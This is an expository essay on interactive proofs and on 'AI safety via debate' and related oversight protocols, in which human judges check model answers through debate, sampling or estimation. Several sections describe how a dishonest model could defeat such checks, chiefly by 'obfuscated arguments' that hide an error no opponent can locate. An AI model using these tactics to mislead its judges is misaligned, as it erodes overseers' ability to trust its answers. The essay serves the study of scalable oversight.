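The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in feasible time. One such question is whether a logical formula can be satisfied, and the certificate is a choice of true or false for each variable that makes the formula true.

It is harder to certify that a formula cannot be satisfied. For "(a or b) and (not a) and (not b)", anyone can confirm this by trying all four assignments of true and false to a and b. But a formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ assignments, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most complexity theorists believe that no system of short certificates covers every unsatisfiable formula, although nobody has proved it.

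Interaction offers a way around this. In a method that Lance Fortnow and three colleagues published in 1990, the verifier first turns the formula into arithmetic. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "not a" becomes 1 − a, "and" becomes multiplication, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. The formula above becomes

P(a, b) = (a + b − ab)(1 − a)(1 − b).

P is 1 for choices that satisfy the formula and 0 for the rest, so the prover is claiming that the four values of P add up to 0. The two sides work with remainders after division by a large prime, such as 1,000,003.

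1. The prover adds P(a, 0) and P(a, 1) and sends the result, a − a². The verifier confirms that its values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 0.
2. The verifier picks a random number for a, say 5, which gives 5 − 25 = −20. The prover sends P(5, b) = −4(5 − 4b)(1 − b). The verifier confirms that its values at b = 0 and b = 1, which are −20 and 0, add up to −20.
3. The verifier picks a random number for b, say 3. The prover's last expression gives −56. The verifier puts 5 and 3 into P, also gets −56, and accepts.

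If some choice satisfied the formula, the true total would not be 0, and a prover claiming 0 would have to send a false expression in the first step. Two different quadratic expressions agree for at most two values of a, so a random value almost always leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. The verifier catches the false claim at the end by doing its own calculation. In an example of this size, a lying prover succeeds at most about 4 times in a million.

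With 300 variables, the verifier needs only 300 rounds, but a prover that adds up the values of P one by one would never finish. Adi Shamir extended the method to every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes. His theorem shows that a convincing conversation exists, but it allows a prover far stronger than any real model, so it doesn't show that a language model could do the prover's part.

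Some families of questions provably need more than a feasible amount of memory to answer, and the theorem also implies that no efficient verifier questioning a single prover can be both sound and complete for them. In that sense, some correct answers are uncheckable even with an all-powerful prover. This limit applies only to whole families, because a verifier could have the answer to any one question built in.

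### Two provers and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed adding a second prover. Two models answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that in this zero-sum game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many are in each half, and answers 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 up. The second number is one too high, so Bob picks that half. Alice has to split it again, and at least one of her new counts must also be wrong. After a few more rounds she is defending the claim that 91 is prime, and the judge only has to test that one number, which is 7 × 13. Checking a claimed count of the primes with up to 100 digits this way would take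 about 333 rounds. But Bob would have to know the true counts, and nobody has a feasible way to calculate them.

With unlimited provers and a feasible number of rounds, debate can also decide every problem in PSPACE. It has an advantage over a single prover when the answer depends on human judgment. In the example with the formula, the verifier could set a to 5 because it had the formula written out, but there is no such formula for whether a person finds a contract clause fair. Shamir's theorem does not hold in general for computations that include such steps. The debate theorem still does, because the judge only asks ordinary questions.

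Irving and colleagues tested the idea with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small classifier, received only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it identified the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the time. Many of the successful lies passed off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Both players could see the right answer, but they could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest player couldn't point to the blank space that rules out an 8.

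### Debates with feasible provers

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem. In the simplest version, one debater writes out all its work, the other points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the work takes T steps, an honest debater needs about T × log T steps, while the number of questions a person must answer doesn't grow with T. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

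Another version allows for disagreement among people. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning. She leaves one out because she predicts that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters. Even if a shift in people's answers moves the conclusion by no more than the same amount, the constants in the published protocol require a sample of about 20 million answers. A tighter proof might show that far fewer are enough.

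These debates also require Alice to write out a complete argument in steps that a person could check. The judge doesn't have to read the whole argument, but the debate doesn't make it any shorter.

### One prover and a few human judgments

Debate works only if the two models are about equally capable and one of them is honest. *How to Avoid Debate* uses only one model. No one-model method can work for every computation, because if the result depends on each of a thousand human judgments, the verifier has to check them all. The paper therefore assumes that the computation is robust, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the human judgments never changes the result.

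One of its protocols works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation, predicting a person's answer to every question that comes up. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the full list of questions and answers, which prevents it from changing the list later.
2. The prover gives a cryptographic proof that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed result.
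3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to a person. It rejects the result if any answer differs.

If ε is 5 percent, the verifier asks 40 questions. The result is right if at most 5 percent of the prover's answers are wrong. If more are wrong, the probability that all 40 checks miss them is at most 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. Asking 90 questions would bring this below 1 percent. The number of questions is the same for a list of a thousand answers as for a list of a million.

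The paper proves three main guarantees. Here d is the number of stages when later questions depend on earlier answers, and the first row leaves out slowly growing factors:

| Assumption | Soundness holds against | Outside answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robust computation | Any prover | About d/ε |
| Robust computation | Provers with feasible computing power | 2/ε |
| Answers follow a polynomial of modest degree | Provers with feasible computing power | 1 |

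The last row suits a database better than a person because the verifier needs the polynomial's value at a random point, which usually doesn't correspond to an ordinary question, just as a = 5 didn't correspond to true or false.

Robustness is a demanding assumption. The paper's opening example is a long legal contract that one bad clause among a thousand would make unacceptable. Random checks would probably miss that clause, just as they missed the single conflict in the conference schedule. The paper suggests making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but it doesn't reduce the checking needed for the contract. If three people judge each of 1,000 clauses, changing two of the 3,000 answers can still change the verdict.

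The verifier also needs a description of the computation to be done. The method doesn't yet cover tasks that people don't know how to do, which the paper leaves as an open problem.

### Errors that neither side can find

When the full argument is too long to write out, a debate can explore only part of it, as in the example with the primes. Bob then has to know which part contains the error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems, in which a dishonest debater could often make it impossible to tell where the error was. Barnes and Christiano call this kind of argument an obfuscated argument.

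In general, to defend a false claim F, Alice picks a related statement A that neither she nor Bob can settle. She then argues that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is wrong, but Bob can't tell which without settling A. Alice can split each claim again in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, her argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong, and she doesn't know which either.

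For example, a fast test can show both debaters that a large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Alice still claims that it is prime, because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but he can't say which without learning something about the factors that he can't feasibly compute.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would succeed, because Bob could explain to the judge that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard. Their flawed arguments about physics had no such weakness for an opponent to point out. They believed they could construct a flawed argument of this kind for every physics question they had been studying, though they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

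Honest arguments can be just as long. Suppose all 1,024 of Alice's steps are right, and Bob falsely claims that there is an error he can't locate. The judge hears the same exchange as before. If she sides with Alice in such cases, she accepts obfuscated arguments and is unsound, but if she sides with Bob, she rejects honest arguments and is incomplete. Checking one random step has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the single error in a flawed argument, and if she has to check every step, the debate saves her no work.

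Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can trust only those conclusions whose full argument the debater could have written out. This class is probably much smaller than PSPACE.

### Estimating instead of finding the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier task. Alice still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right, and loses if she is wrong. They repeat this with smaller parts until a person can judge one directly.

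Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, one of them is wrong, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each part a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice will most likely pick a true part, for which his estimate is only ten percentage points off. If she hides the error among ten smaller parts in the next round, he will be off by about one point. So Alice gains very little from obfuscation, even though Bob never finds the error.

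An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every question that might come up as the debate continues and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the answer to each part with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning this majority would require changing a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 1,000 steps, one error anywhere ruins the conclusion, so ρ is 1,000.

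The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the depth of the debate. At depth 3, that is 1/256 for ρ = 4 but one trillionth for ρ = 1,000, which is far too small to train a model on. When the only arguments available are unstable, the protocol rejects them, even if they are right. It therefore keeps soundness but gives up completeness for these arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a system could combine Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument with debate for the parts that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

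Their soundness guarantee holds on average over questions, not in the worst case. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing that strategy needs the true answers, so training would have to find the strategy another way. Bob's computation may also scale with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts in each round, which is about a billion for ten parts. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 revision corrects it.

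*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a different reply, in which Bob tests Alice on similar problems to which he already knows the answers. For example, he could multiply two large primes and ask her which range contains a factor. If she can't tell him, her claims that a range contains no factor are weak evidence. This test works for some kinds of problem but not others.

### Answers without a known short argument

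An experienced doctor may recognise a disease in a scan without being able to list the steps behind the diagnosis. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by finding patterns in data, and debate mainly checks the first kind. They think experts can be justifiably confident in many answers that they can't defend with an explicit argument a layperson could follow.

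A model's pattern recognition is itself a computation, so in principle someone could break it into simple steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* accepts this but points out that there may be far too many steps for people to check. If a model reaches an answer in a million steps and the version for people takes the cube of that number, that version has 10¹⁸ steps. Justifying a rule of thumb that a model learned in training might require an argument as long as the training data.

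A judge can sometimes check an argument about concepts she doesn't know. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows no category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. If both debaters agree that the "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that there is only one forgetful functor, and that it has only one left adjoint, she can conclude that there is only one free functor. But this works only when explicit rules govern the concepts, and a doctor has no such rules for sensing that a scan looks wrong.

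A contest can sometimes replace the missing argument. An amateur can't judge a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than people do. But if two copies of the program finish the game, she can count the score. The result is evidence about the move, though not proof, because both copies may make the same error in evaluating the position.

For most learned answers, the best available evidence is the model's record on similar cases, which doesn't show whether the latest answer is right. It is rarely possible to prove that no short argument supports such an answer, so someone may still find one.

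### Questions without an agreed answer

Soundness and completeness presuppose that an answer is either right or wrong. Some statements are not obviously either, such as "The King of France is bald", since France has no king. Barnes and Christiano therefore had judges decide which of two answers was better rather than whether a claim was true. This always produces a winner, but both answers may be bad.

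The debaters can also argue that a question has no clear answer. In an example by Irving and colleagues, Alice suggests Alaska for a holiday and Bob suggests Bali. Alice could instead argue that the two are too different to compare. To refute her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks no advantage of Alaska offsets. The judge has to reward justified admissions of ignorance without making them a way to win every debate, and she may not notice if she rewards them too much or too little.

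On moral questions, a judge may also start with a firm opinion. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it would talk people out of mistaken moral views. They suggest testing whether longer debates reduce bias on a subject where people are known to be biased. That test requires researchers to agree on what counts as bias, and they don't agree on the most contested moral questions.

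Parts of a contested answer may still be checkable. A reader can verify the facts it relies on, or test whether a model applies its stated principle consistently, as researchers did when GPT-5.2 had to choose between four men and four women. The reader can also replace the question with one about people's opinions. People may not agree on whether a clause is fair, but whether most of a particular panel would call it fair has a definite answer. The 2023 debates of Brown-Cohen and colleagues can check such predictions, though their guarantees require a majority of at least about two-thirds. The result shows only what the panel thinks. If all its members share a prejudice, even a perfectly sound and complete check can correctly report that they call the clause fair when it is unfair.
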